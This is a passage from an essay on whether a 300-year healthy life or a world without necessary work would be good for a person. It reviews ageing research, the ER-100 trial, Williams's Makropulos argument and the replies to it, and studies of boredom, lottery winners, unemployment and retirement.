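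Recent gains in life expectancy have added both healthy years and years in poor health. Armin Garmany and Andre Terzic reported in 2024 that people worldwide could expect to spend an average of 9.6 years in poor health, up from 8.5 in 2000, because life expectancy had risen faster than healthy life expectancy.

The late decline in wellbeing seems to be tied more closely to approaching death than to age. In 2008, Denis Gerstorf and colleagues studied the earlier answers of older Berliners who had since died. Years left to live predicted the fall in satisfaction better than age did, and the fall became steeper about four years before death. If this pattern held for longer lives, Marta's decline would come near the end of her 300 years, not at 70. Extending the curve from 70 to 96 over three centuries would be a mistake, because many of the people it covers were close to death.

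None of these studies can show what healthy life is like after 120, but they suggest that much of the unhappiness of old age comes from illness, loss and dying, which a treatment for ageing might postpone. Whether a life could become unbearably boring even without these troubles is a separate question.

### The first attempt to rejuvenate cells in patients

A treatment would have to slow or reverse ageing itself to give Marta more healthy years. ER-100, from the Boston company Life Biosciences, has come closest to attempting this in people. It is the first therapy to partly reprogram cells in patients.

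Researchers have known since 2006 that four genes can turn a mature cell back into something like an embryonic one. A nerve cell in the eye that reverted this far would stop working and might form a tumour. ER-100 is meant to make old nerve cells work like young ones while they remain nerve cells. It uses three of the four genes and leaves out the one most closely linked to cancer. A harmless virus carries the three genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain. The genes switch on when the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline and switch off when the patient stops (Ledford, 2026, *World-first*).

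The first patient was a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. He could see only about half of what was in front of him. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes his injection in California in April 2026, and Life Biosciences (2026) announced it on 9 June.

The company presented its first results in October. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reports that the treatment appeared safe in three people and that two of them showed early signs of better vision. According to a Chinese report, DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), all three received the lowest dose in one eye and took a vision test 56 days later in which they responded to faint spots of light. Two of them improved by more than 4 decibels at 28% or more of the tested points. At those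 points, they could detect light about two and a half times dimmer than before.

This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that ER-100 works. The trial has no control group, and patients can do better on the vision test because they are more alert or have had practice. The company has not released the full maps of the patients' vision, and nobody yet knows whether the improvement will last once the genes are turned off. The next group of glaucoma patients will receive three times the dose. The plan is to treat up to 18 people, including six with a different optic nerve disease, and follow them for up to five years.

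Even if the treatment succeeded completely, it would be far from lengthening life, because restoring some cells in one eye would not slow ageing in the heart or brain. Life Biosciences told Ledford that it is not currently trying to rejuvenate the whole body. That would require reaching many kinds of cells without causing cancer in any of them. Matt Kaeberlein, who co-founded a company that works on healthy ageing, told Ledford that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high". The eye is a sensible place to start because a mistake there is less likely to kill the patient.

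In 2024, the company Rejuvenate Bio reported that very old mice given the same three genes throughout their bodies lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, against about nine for untreated mice. That doubled their remaining time but lengthened their whole lives by only about 7%, because they were already 124 weeks old. Human trials are moving to other organs one at a time. The Chinese outlet 红星新闻, in *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026), reports that another company, NewLimit, plans its first trial for 2027, starting with fatty liver disease.

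People would still die if ageing stopped. If Marta's yearly risk of dying stayed at one in 1,000, roughly that of a healthy young adult, she would have about a 74% chance of surviving the full 300 years.

### How long people want to live

When the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults in 2013 how long they would like to live, the median answer was 90. 38% said they would want a treatment that slowed ageing and let people live to at least 120, and 56% said they would not. Yet 68% thought most other people would want it.

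Many people may have pictured decades in a nursing home. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that Donner, Fortney and colleagues published in 2016, about four in five wanted to live to 120 or longer if they were guaranteed physical and mental health, and fewer did without the guarantee. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the difference between 38% and four in five does not measure the effect of guaranteeing health. But the difference within the second survey suggests that much of the reluctance to live longer is about frailty.

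Some people would not want to live forever even if they could avoid the frailty of old age. In 2021, Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey asked 911 adults whether they would use a treatment that let them live forever at an age of their choice. A third said yes, 42% said no and the rest were unsure. Young adults most wanted to stay at about 23, while the oldest group chose 50 on average.

These answers matter to a desire theorist, but they are weaker evidence of how people would fare. Healthy people often misjudge what life with a disability would be like, and they have even less information about what life would be like at 200.

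## Whether an unending life would become unbearable

Illness and dying explain much of the unhappiness of old age. The best-known argument that 300 healthy years would still be bad draws on Karel Čapek's play *The Makropulos Case*, later an opera by Leoš Janáček, about a woman who has almost exactly the life Marta is first offered. The physician to a sixteenth-century emperor tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. It keeps her at the same age for 300 years, and she becomes a celebrated singer. By the age of 342 she is cold, bored and indifferent, and singing means no more to her than silence. She turns down another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest.

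The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) argued in *The Makropulos case* that anyone who lived long enough would end up like Elina. He concluded that it is a good thing that we die.

### Williams's argument

Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is one that a person has on the assumption that they will go on living. Someone in pain may want medicine for as long as they live and still wish that their life were over. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a child grow up, gives a person a reason to go on living. Most people have many categorical desires but seldom notice that these give them a reason to live, because they never have to ask whether to go on.

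Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct the argument in seven steps. A slightly shorter version runs as follows:

1. A person has a reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires.
2. Every categorical desire runs out in time, because she either fulfils it or loses interest in it.
3. If she lives long enough, she will therefore have either no categorical desires or only new ones.
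4. If her character stays the same, she cannot keep finding new ones, and she will become permanently bored.
5. If her character changes enough to supply new ones, the later life is not one she can now hope for as her own.
6. She therefore has no reason now to want to live past the point where her present desires run out.

Whether step 1 is true depends on the theory of wellbeing. A desire theorist could accept it, but a hedonist would say that pleasant days are reason enough to go on. An objective list theorist might agree with the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who argued that Mother Teresa's life would have had meaning even if she had found every moment of her work boring. This example shows that boredom doesn't make a life meaningless, but it may not refute step 1, because a bored Mother Teresa would presumably still have wanted to help the poor.

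### Whether desires run out

Fischer's *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) was an early reply to step 2. It distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves, such as climbing Everest, which many people would want to do only once, from pleasures that are repeatable if spaced out, such as good food, music and sex. The philosopher Corliss Lamont remarked that he still liked water after drinking it for 62 years. A person who plays a favourite song all day will soon hate it, but may love it for life if they play it every few months.

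In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) later added projects that concern other people or the wider world. New diseases will keep appearing for doctors to cure, and by the time a reader finishes today's books, novelists will have written more. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that pessimists picture life as a library with a fixed number of books, which an immortal would eventually finish. Friendship fits this picture especially badly, since nobody says they have had many friends and have got all there is to get from them.

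This reply does not answer the philosopher Shelly Kagan's worry. He thinks that after millions of paintings there would still be some you had not seen, but none that could engage you afresh. Pereira and Timmerman describe this as a threshold number of repetitions, after which satisfying a desire again has no value at all. They object that nothing seems to determine where the threshold lies. Value could also decline without ever reaching zero. If the hundredth novel gave Marta a hundredth of the pleasure of the first, and the thousandth a thousandth, no novel would be worthless and her total pleasure would grow without limit. But a thousandth of the original pleasure might not be worth an evening, so a decline that never reaches zero helps her only if it is slow.

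In *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, Gorman defends a version of the argument that does not depend on the world running out of new things to do. What a person can take a real interest in depends on who she is and what she has already done, so her interests may run out even if the world's possibilities are endless. She could not gain a new interest by deciding to like something just to stay interested. The interest must also be the kind that gives someone a reason to live, unlike an airline passenger's interest in finding her seat. On this view, repeatable pleasures don't solve the problem either, because boredom is a response to a lack of interest and can set in while an activity is still pleasant.

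But Gorman also thinks some desires could last forever. A painter who wants to surpass her best picture can succeed and then want to surpass the new one. Someone who wants to do a good deed every day will keep meeting people with new problems. These examples seem to refute step 2 as a claim about everyone, though they do not show how many people have such desires.

### Desires that come back

In 2005, Jeremy Wisnewski argued that a categorical desire can run out and later revive. He imagined an immortal who wants to be the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. After almost a million years he has done it, and he sinks into boredom. A few hundred years later someone invents a new instrument, and he has something to live for again. Wisnewski's other example was a desire for every possible bodily pleasure, which new technology revives in the same way.

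Burley (2008) replied in *Immortality and boredom* that the musician could take little satisfaction in winning. If Gulliver beats the tiny Lilliputians in a race by walking briskly, he achieves his aim but has little to be proud of. A musician with a million years to practise has a similar advantage over mortal rivals. Burley found the life of bodily pleasure even shallower, and thought Wisnewski had merely assumed that an immortal would not tire of it.

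The Gulliver objection works only against desires to beat other people, so it doesn't apply to a musician who simply loves learning instruments. Gorman objects more generally that each new instrument would have to be different in an interesting way, and a trumpet with a slightly longer bell might not be. Wisnewski's musician also has to get through centuries of boredom without knowing whether anyone will invent another instrument.

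Forgetting might also prevent boredom, without any inventions. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw pointed out that being bored by *Hamlet* the twentieth time depends on remembering the other nineteen. With an ordinary human memory, Marta might come back to the piano after a century with most of her old excitement. Roy Perrett found such a life "nauseating", since the person would keep losing any progress she made. Gorman expects that some people would find it futile to take up a project they had probably exhausted before, and that others would not mind.

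This is why Gorman concludes that the outcome depends on the individual. To stay engaged forever, a person needs either a desire that never runs out or the temperament not to mind repeating projects they have forgotten. But they would have to live much longer than anyone has to find out whether they have either.

### Whether a changed person can look forward to her own future

Williams would object that new interests would make Marta too different from the woman who accepted the offer. This could mean that she would literally be someone else, but whether that is true depends on which theory of personal identity is correct. More plausibly, it means that she would still be Marta but has no reason now to look forward to that life.

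Jeff McMahan's example of a cure makes this reading seem plausible. A twenty-year-old will die within five years unless she takes a treatment that would give her about sixty more happy years. The treatment would also change her personality, so that she would come to love music she now despises and drift away from her closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse.

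The cure acts all at once, however, while Marta would change over centuries. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a long life to a rope made of overlapping threads, none of which runs the whole length. Marta might take up astronomy at 90 while she still loved gardening, and lose interest in gardening at 130 while she still loved astronomy. Marya Schechtman answers that a person can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly. If Marta were going to become a fanatic she would now detest, it would not comfort her much to know that the change would be gradual.

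Childhood poses a more serious problem for step 5. David Benatar points out that young children have almost none of the desires they will have as adults. *The (un)desirability of immortality* gives the example of one of its two authors, who as a child wanted to be a professional footballer and had no idea what a philosopher did. If a complete change of desires removed the reason to go on living, that child would have had no reason to grow up, which is absurd. Marta should therefore be concerned with how she changes. She would have a reason to avoid a future in which she became a fanatic, but not one in which she just had unfamiliar hobbies.

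If Marta kept her character, she might also suffer for reasons that have little to do with boredom. Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, develops a passing remark by Williams about a person whose character stays fixed while her experiences keep changing, and argues that such a person may withdraw from the world to protect what she still values. Older people often complain about new slang, bad manners or the closing of local shops. Each change is small, but Marta would live through several lifetimes' worth of them. Unlike Elina, who withdrew because she no longer cared about anything, Marta might withdraw because she cared about things that had gone, and more novelty would make this worse.

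### Very long, endless and escapable lives

Marta's offer is for 300 years, so an argument about eternity may not apply to it. Suppose she needs three absorbing interests at a time and each lasts ten years. She would need 90 over 300 years, so 150 would be enough, but 60 would run out after 200 years. In an endless life, any finite number would run out. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think 300 years is too short for everyone to lose interest in life. According to IEET, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that Williams's reasoning applies to very long lives as much as to endless ones. But Elina, who is weary at 342, is fictional, and nobody knows whether her weariness is typical.

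Even without ageing or illness, Marta could die in an accident. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call this kind of life medical immortality and distinguish it from true immortality, in which nothing can kill a person. In 2010 the researcher Steven Austad estimated that medical immortals would live for 5,775 years on average. If their yearly risk of death never changed, about half would die within 4,000 years.

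An immortal might also suffer a different kind of boredom, in which she still has projects but cannot get started on them. Todd May and Martha Nussbaum argued that much of the intensity of human life comes from knowing that time is short, and someone who will always have time can always put things off. A medical immortal can still die, so she does not always have time. Even a true immortal would have some deadlines, such as seeing the pyramids before they crumble or being there when a child takes her first steps.

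Beglin raises a subtler problem in *Immortality, Boredom, and Standing for Something*. Devoting one's life to a person or a cause means something partly because one cannot devote it to everything. If someone has 600 "close" friends, each of them will doubt that the friendship is close. Similarly, an endless series of life's works might make each one less meaningful. Beglin has true immortality in mind, so the worry applies only weakly to Marta. Over 300 years she might have five careers and three marriages, but people who remarry today don't usually think the second marriage makes the first meaningless.

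Whether someone who takes the elixir can later stop may matter most. Gorman compares refusing it, which has some finite value, with taking it and being either engaged forever, which has infinite positive value, or bored forever, which has infinite negative value. The average of those two infinities is undefined, and Gorman advises great caution. Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing is just as risky, because one might miss out on infinite good.

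The total value of a 300-year life is finite, so we can estimate what the option to end it early is worth. As an invented example, suppose a good year is worth 5 points to Marta, a year of permanent boredom is worth −5, and she has a 20% chance of becoming permanently bored after the first century. If she does, dying then would spare her 200 years of boredom, which total −1,000 points. Since the chance of this is 20%, the option to die is worth 200 points on average.

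| Marta's choice | If she stays engaged (80%) | If boredom sets in (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, and live 25 more good years | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Accept, with no way to stop | 1,500 | −500 | 1,100 |
| Accept, and stop after ten bored years | 1,500 | 450 | 1,290 |

If she can stop the treatment, even the unlucky Marta does better than if she had refused it. Elina could stop, because her elixir wore off unless she took it again. But a treatment that lapses by default is risky, because depression can also make everything seem pointless. Someone with treatable depression might decline the next dose when she would have recovered.

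Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, defends Williams while accepting that we might never run out of things to live for. Hauskeller thinks Williams needs only the weaker claim that we might run out, and that if we did, we would have died too late. The life in the table that ends with ten bored years ends too late in this sense. Those years are a real loss, and a larger one for someone who cares about the shape of a life as well as its total wellbeing. But they would justify refusing the offer only if they spoiled the century that came before them. Many people today also die later than would have been best for them, and few would conclude that they should have died at sixty.

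### What boredom research can test

Psychologists began studying boredom about a century ago because of factory work. Scientific American's *Bored?* describes a 1926 paper in which A. Hudson Davies blamed workers' boredom on repetition and their lack of interest in small, fragmented tasks. Researchers still disagree about what boredom is. In *Same Same but Different*, Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli (2022) note that both researchers and the public struggle to distinguish it from similar states.

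Many current accounts trace boredom to attention. In 2012 John Eastwood and colleagues defined it as wanting to engage in satisfying activity but being unable to. In 2018 Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson added lack of meaning as a second cause. In their model, people become bored when a task is too easy or too hard to hold their attention, when it does not serve anything they value, or both. A nurse filling in a difficult but pointless form may concentrate hard and still be bored.

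Elina fits these accounts only partly. Her problem looks like a complete failure of meaning, but someone bored in Eastwood's sense still wants something to do. A person with no desires left might be closer to apathy or depression. If so, studies of ordinary boredom may have little bearing on her case, and the word "boredom" makes her condition sound more familiar than it is.

The most famous experiment on the subject has the same limitation. In 2014 Wilson and colleagues left people alone in a room for 15 minutes with nothing to do but think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. They had already tried the shock and said they would pay to avoid it. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women pressed the button at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times. The result suggests that many people would rather feel pain than have nothing to do, although some of them may just have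 been curious. The participants lacked anything to hold their attention for 15 minutes, which Marta could fix with a book, but they had not run out of reasons to live.

In a 2017 study by Alycia Chin and colleagues, older adults reported less boredom than younger ones, which is encouraging at first sight. The study collected over 1.1 million reports of mood and activity from 3,867 American adults, about 63% of whom felt bored at least once in ten days. Differences in how people spent their time explained up to a third of the gaps in boredom between groups. Older people may be better at choosing what to do, or have more freedom to choose it.

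If boredom built up steadily with every year of experience, it should be highest among the old, but the study found the opposite. Williams could reply that interests run out like fuel in a car, which drives equally well until the tank is empty. Even if Marta had only 60 interests, she wouldn't notice them running out in an ordinary lifetime. The data are therefore evidence against a gradual decline, but hardly any evidence against a sudden one at 250.

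Personality gives better support to Gorman's view that people would differ. Some people are bored far more often than others, and *The Good of Boredom* lists studies linking this tendency to depression, anxiety, anger and loneliness. Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish habitual boredom from boredom with a particular situation to argue that Williams never showed boredom to be inevitable. Someone can tire of many particular things without becoming habitually bored. If Marta has not often been bored in her first sixty years, that is a modest reason for optimism about her first extra century.

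These findings are relevant to what the argument says about repetition, spacing and differences between people. Steps 2 and 4 also require a person's stock of possible interests to be finite, and the findings cannot show whether it is, because nobody has lived long enough to exhaust it. Steps 1 and 5 are about what gives a person reason to want a future, and more data would not settle them, even if it came from someone who had lived to 360.

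### Variety as a good in itself

Most wellbeing researchers study happiness or meaning in life. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate have proposed a third kind of good life, the psychologically rich life, which contains varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. These experiences need not be pleasant. Someone might spend a lonely year working in a foreign city, achieve nothing in particular, and still be glad to have done it.

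In 2020 Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries to choose between a happy life, a meaningful one and a psychologically rich one. Between 7% and 17% chose the rich life, depending on the country. When asked about what they most regretted, about 28% of the Americans surveyed and 35% of the Koreans said that undoing it would have made their lives psychologically richer. Making people choose only one kind of life probably understates how many want some richness as well, and the answers about regret depend on people's guesses about how their lives would otherwise have gone.

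If richness is a separate good, a longer life has an advantage that happiness ratings don't measure. Marta could learn Japanese, live on four continents and raise a second family, and still rate her life 7 throughout. Unlike a good mood, which has to be renewed every day, interesting experiences add up over a life. An objective list theorist could put variety on the list and count each new experience as a gain.

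However, richness might become harder to find with age. An experience has to be unfamiliar to change someone's view of the world, and by 300 Marta's view would have changed many times. New things would keep appearing, but Behrendt's curmudgeon shows that people don't always welcome them. A taste for variety would protect Marta best if she already had it when she took the offer. If she took up Japanese only to avoid boredom, Gorman would compare her to the passenger looking for her seat.

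## Wealth, abundance and life without necessary work

The designed world in Marta's third offer would presumably give her whatever money can buy, without her having to work for it. The closest cases so far are people who have won fortunes, countries that have grown much richer, and people who have lost or left their jobs. Wealth seems to have done most people some good, while the effect of not working has depended heavily on why they stopped.

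### Lottery winners

The best-known evidence that wealth does not make people happier comes from a small study. In 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 people who had experienced neither. Everyone rated their past and present happiness from 0 to 5, and how much they enjoyed everyday things such as talking with a friend.

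| Group | Past happiness | Present happiness | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 3.77 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Comparison group | 3.32 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 4.41 | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, and they enjoyed everyday things less. Diener, Lucas and Scollon calculated in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which most psychologists would call a large difference. Many people have cited the original study as proof that both winners and accident victims soon return to normal, but that is wrong for the accident victims.

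The study was too small to show whether winning made people happier. If winning had raised happiness by half a standard deviation, a comparison of 22 winners with 22 other people would have detected the increase only a little more than a third of the time.

A much larger Swedish study by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, published in 2020, gave a different answer. In 2016 they surveyed people who had played one of two lotteries between 5 and 22 years earlier. Of the 3,334 who replied, just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor, or roughly $230,000. Because lotteries award prizes at random, comparing winners with non-winners can show the effect of the money itself, as Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?* explains.

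Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and the difference had not faded after more than ten years. They also reported being slightly happier, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. In Stockholm University's account of the study, Lindqvist suggests that people asked about happiness think of how they feel at the moment, while people asked about satisfaction consider whether they have what they can reasonably demand of life. If so, the prizes improved wellbeing more on a desire theory than on a hedonist one.

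The winners were more satisfied with their finances, but not with their health, family or friends. Most still had a good part of the money ten years later. Many also cut their working hours, which may have added to their satisfaction, although the study could not separate the effect of the extra time from that of the extra money. Cesarini told the NZ Herald that there is a "widespread misperception" that science has proved winning often makes people miserable. A German study of 342 winners, described in Money magazine, also contradicts the older research.

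About a third of the people who received the Swedish survey did not answer it, and unhappy winners may have been less willing to reply. A more serious problem with applying the results to Marta is that lottery winners become richer than their neighbours, whereas everyone in the designed world would be rich. She would not get whatever part of the gain comes from being richer than others.

### When everyone gets richer

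In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin described what is now called the Easterlin paradox. At any one time, richer people tend to be more satisfied than poorer people, and richer countries more satisfied than poorer ones. But when a country grows richer over several decades, its average satisfaction often stays about the same. Some economists dispute the pattern. Prati and Senik note that it appears in most developed countries, and in India and Bangladesh, but not in China or in central and eastern Europe.

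Easterlin thought that people want more as they earn more, and that they judge their incomes against other people's. Either tendency would mean that making everyone richer does little for satisfaction. But if people instead use the rating scale differently as they get richer, abundance could be making them more satisfied while their ratings stay flat.

Prati and Senik calculated how American satisfaction would have changed if rescaling were the whole explanation. They used surveys from 1959 to 2008 that asked people to rate their current lives, and their lives five years earlier, on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). The average rating was 6.58 in 1959. In 1964 it was 6.81, but people now rated their lives of five years before at only 5.92. The same thing happened in every survey. On average, Americans thought they had climbed about three-quarters of a step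 in five years, even though their ratings at the time showed no clear trend.

Bad memory could explain part of this gap. To estimate how much, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to recall how satisfied they had been. People remembered their earlier satisfaction as 0.12 points lower than they had reported. Adding 0.12 to the 1964 recollection gives 6.04. If the bottom of the ladder did not move, the scale must have stretched by about 9% (6.58 / 6.04). The 6.81 that Americans reported in 1964 would then equal 7.4 on the 1959 ladder (6.81 × 1.09).

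Repeating this step for each five-year period up to 2008 gives an average of 17.2 on the 1959 ladder. If the whole ladder moved up instead of stretching, satisfaction roughly doubled. Income per person almost tripled over the same years, so the paradox disappears on either assumption.

A score of 17.2 is hard to believe, because it would put the average American of 2008 far above the best life that people in 1959 could imagine for themselves. Small errors also build up when the calculation repeats them every five years. Satisfaction still rose clearly when Prati and Senik assumed a memory error five times as large. But Easterlin suspected that people judge the past by their present wants, and the two-week test would miss this error because wants hardly change in two weeks, though they may change a lot in five years.

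Ukraine tests the method in the opposite direction. Ukrainians gave their lives the same average rating in 2023, during the war, as in 2018. But in 2023 they remembered their lives five years earlier as about two points better than people had rated them at the time. Corrected for this gap, satisfaction fell by about two points. The Ukrainian economy grew by 5.3% in 2023, so the method does not just reproduce economic growth.

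This result is much easier to believe than the flat ratings, but it doesn't prove that people rescaled. Ukrainians may have remembered peacetime as happier than it felt, as Brickman's accident victims may have when they rated their past at 4.41. Millions of people had also fled the country by 2023, so the two surveys sampled different populations.

Prati and Senik also checked their corrected index against whether 990 British residents said they felt better or worse than a year ago. Changes in the index had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.60 with these answers, compared with 0.34 for changes in the ordinary ratings. Some of this improvement is automatic, because people compared their present and past lives twice in the same interview. More direct evidence of rescaling comes from a separate American survey, in which 42% said that their idea of the best possible life had risen over the past five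 years and 20% said it had fallen.

Prati and Senik do not claim to have separated rescaling from adaptation. Taking the ordinary ratings at face value means assuming that nobody rescales, while the reconstruction is accurate only if nobody adapts. They call both assumptions implausibly extreme and expect the truth to lie in between. If they are right, abundance would do Marta more good than her ratings showed, but nobody can yet say how much more.

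### Losing a job and retiring from one

Many of the lottery winners gained free time as well as money, because they worked less. People who stop working for other reasons fare very differently from one another.

*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined 188 publications on 65,911 people followed through events such as marriage, bereavement, unemployment and retirement. For most events, life satisfaction changed more, and more consistently, than people's feelings did. An event's supposed desirability did not predict its effect, which is a reason to be wary of assuming that a life without work would suit people because it sounds pleasant.

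People usually adapt to marriage or childbirth within a few years, according to Luhmann and Intelisano, but unemployment is one of the events with more lasting effects. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) found that Germans recovered from the layoff itself, but men who stayed unemployed showed little sign of adapting.

Unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, which makes it hard to tell whether job loss itself lowers satisfaction. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* describes how to avoid this problem by studying people who lost their jobs because their whole company closed. Closures affect happy and unhappy workers alike, and the satisfaction of those who lost their jobs this way still fell.

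In 2010, Andreas Knabe and colleagues found that unemployed Germans were much less satisfied with their lives than employed ones, but felt about as good over the course of a day. They felt worse than employed people during similar activities, but because they were not at work, they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. A hedonist might conclude that unemployment had done them little harm, while someone who equates wellbeing with life satisfaction would say it had harmed them a great deal.

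Retirement also ends paid work, but it often does no harm. Zhou (2022), in *Changes in Subjective Well-Being During Retirement Transition*, followed 3,328 Chinese adults and found that their satisfaction began to rise two years before they retired and stayed higher for at least four years afterwards. The analysis adjusted for health and finances. Studies elsewhere have found gains, losses or no change. *The Impact of Retirement on Happiness and Loneliness in Poland* reports that control over the decision seems to matter a lot, since people who retire against their will tend to be lonelier and less satisfied.

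### A town without its factory

Marienthal, a small town near Vienna, became a whole community without work when its textile factory closed in 1930, leaving about 1,200 workers without jobs. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld had been thinking about a study of leisure, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020), and the residents now had plenty of free time. Between November 1931 and May 1932, a team of 17 studied how they lived.

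Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel reported in 1933 that people with unlimited free time did less with it. Residents borrowed about half as many library books in 1931 as in 1929, although the library had stopped charging for loans. Men walked slowly and kept stopping in the street. When the researchers asked them to write down what they had done each hour, many could account for very little of the day. Women still had meals to cook and children to look after, and their days kept much of their old routine.

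According to the House of Austrian History, this picture of a "tired community" disappointed people on both sides of politics. Socialists had hoped the unemployed would become revolutionaries, and free-market supporters had expected people to do better for themselves once they lost social support. Jahoda and colleagues thought that shrinking opportunities had lowered people's aspirations, so they made less use of the opportunities they still had. A resident who wanted little might have reported fairly high satisfaction while living a much narrower life than before.

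But Marienthal was also very poor. The researchers sorted families by attitude and found that "unbroken" families had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult, while apathetic families had 19. Some of the tiredness may have come from worry and bad food, which the designed world would not have.

### Pay, status, structure and purpose

Marie Jahoda later argued that a job provides more than pay. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them status and keeps them active. Unemployment takes away all of these at once, so researchers can't tell from unemployment alone which matters most. Comparing different ways of leaving work helps to separate their effects.

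| Group | Income | Status | Structure from work | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who lose their jobs | Falls | Falls | Lost | Falls, often for years |
| Unemployed people who reach retirement | Changes little | Rises | Already lost | Rises |
| People who choose to retire | Pension | Mostly kept | Lost | Mixed, often steady or higher |
| Large lottery winners | Rises | Mostly kept | Reduced by choice | Rises |

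The second row comes from a 2014 study by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, which followed Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. They had no job before or after, but they became considerably more satisfied when they retired. The most likely explanation is that German society expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to work.

Status would be less of a problem in the designed world, because nobody there would need a job. Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed Britons were less unhappy when more people around them were also unemployed. But the people of Marienthal became resigned even though nearly everyone there was out of work. Overall, the comparisons suggest that poverty and lost status cause much of the harm of unemployment. They do not show that structure and purpose are unimportant, since people who retire by choice have usually had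 years to plan what to do instead.

### Meaning in poor and rich countries

Life satisfaction may be the wrong measure of what people lose when they are no longer needed. Psychologists also ask people whether their lives have meaning. In 2016, Frank Martela and Michael Steger distinguished three senses of meaning in life: that one's life makes sense, that it has aims, and that it matters. A retired engineer might understand her life and feel that it was worthwhile, but have nothing she is trying to do.

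Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener reported in 2014, using a poll from 132 countries, that people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Life satisfaction was higher in rich countries. Religion seemed to explain much of the difference in meaning, because people in poorer countries were more religious.

This finding does not show that hardship gives life meaning or that wealth takes it away. People in different cultures may have understood the poll's single yes-or-no question differently, and rich and poor countries differ in many other ways. If religion is the main explanation, meaning depends less on having necessary work than on belonging to a tradition. Marta could take any faith she has into the designed world, but rich societies have tended to become less religious, and hers might too.

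Older people in rich countries still want to matter to others. *Older Canadians' Identity and Well-Being in Retirement* suggests that the desire to stay engaged, contribute to society and feel they belong may be at least as important to their wellbeing as money and health. Retired people can satisfy this desire by looking after grandchildren or running a food bank, because other people still have problems they can help solve.

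### A world with nothing left to solve

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligent AI safely, govern it well and use it to solve all their practical problems. In this "solved world", machines do everything better than people can, so nobody needs human effort for anything.

Bostrom calls the first stage, in which people lose paid work, shallow redundancy. They could still get fit, learn Japanese or bring up children. Under deep redundancy, people wouldn't need even these efforts to get the results. Tiny machines could exercise a person's muscles during sleep, and a change to the brain could provide a knowledge of Japanese without any study. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that most earlier utopias were shallow in a similar sense, because their inhabitants still had problems but handled them better.

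Bostrom thinks technology could remove feelings of boredom in a world without necessary work. It is harder to say whether people's lives would really be interesting, fulfilling or meaningful. Purpose is the most vulnerable. For example, someone who chooses to train for a marathon when she could become just as fit overnight may feel that she is only pretending to need the effort.

Bostrom offers several replacements for necessary work. The most basic is pleasure, which would be plentiful. People could also fill their days with worthwhile experiences, such as those of beauty or understanding. They could do things for their own sake, as people do when they sing in the bath. They could create purposes by accepting rules, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Other people and tradition could also give them purposes. For example, if Marta's sister wants Marta herself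 to speak at her funeral, a machine can't take Marta's place, even if it gives better speeches.

Critics quoted on Overcoming Bias complain that the book surveys possible answers without choosing between them. The evidence about work helps to rank some of those answers, at least under shallow redundancy.

People can keep doing activities for their own sake, and pursuing purposes they have invented, even when machines do better. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and millions of people still play. But the men in Marienthal stopped reading even though they had time and a library, so having time and something enjoyable to do is not always enough. Poverty may explain why they stopped, although the women were just as poor and kept busy because their families depended on them. Marta would probably do better with activities that other people expected her to turn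 up for, such as a choir, than with hobbies she could drop at any time.

Purposes that come from other people therefore look like the most promising of Bostrom's replacements. They fit what retired people say they want, and the finding that religious people more often see meaning in their lives. Marta also does not need to be the best at anything to have such purposes, though other people must continue to want her in particular. If her friends came to prefer artificial companions who were funnier and never tired, she could lose this source of purpose as well.

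None of the evidence comes from people living in deep redundancy, because even the richest lottery winner still has to exercise to get fit. The futurist Chace doubts that any world could reach deep redundancy, arguing that solving one problem has always revealed several new ones. If Chace is right, Marta's world would resemble a comfortable retirement, and studies of retirement would be a fair guide to it.

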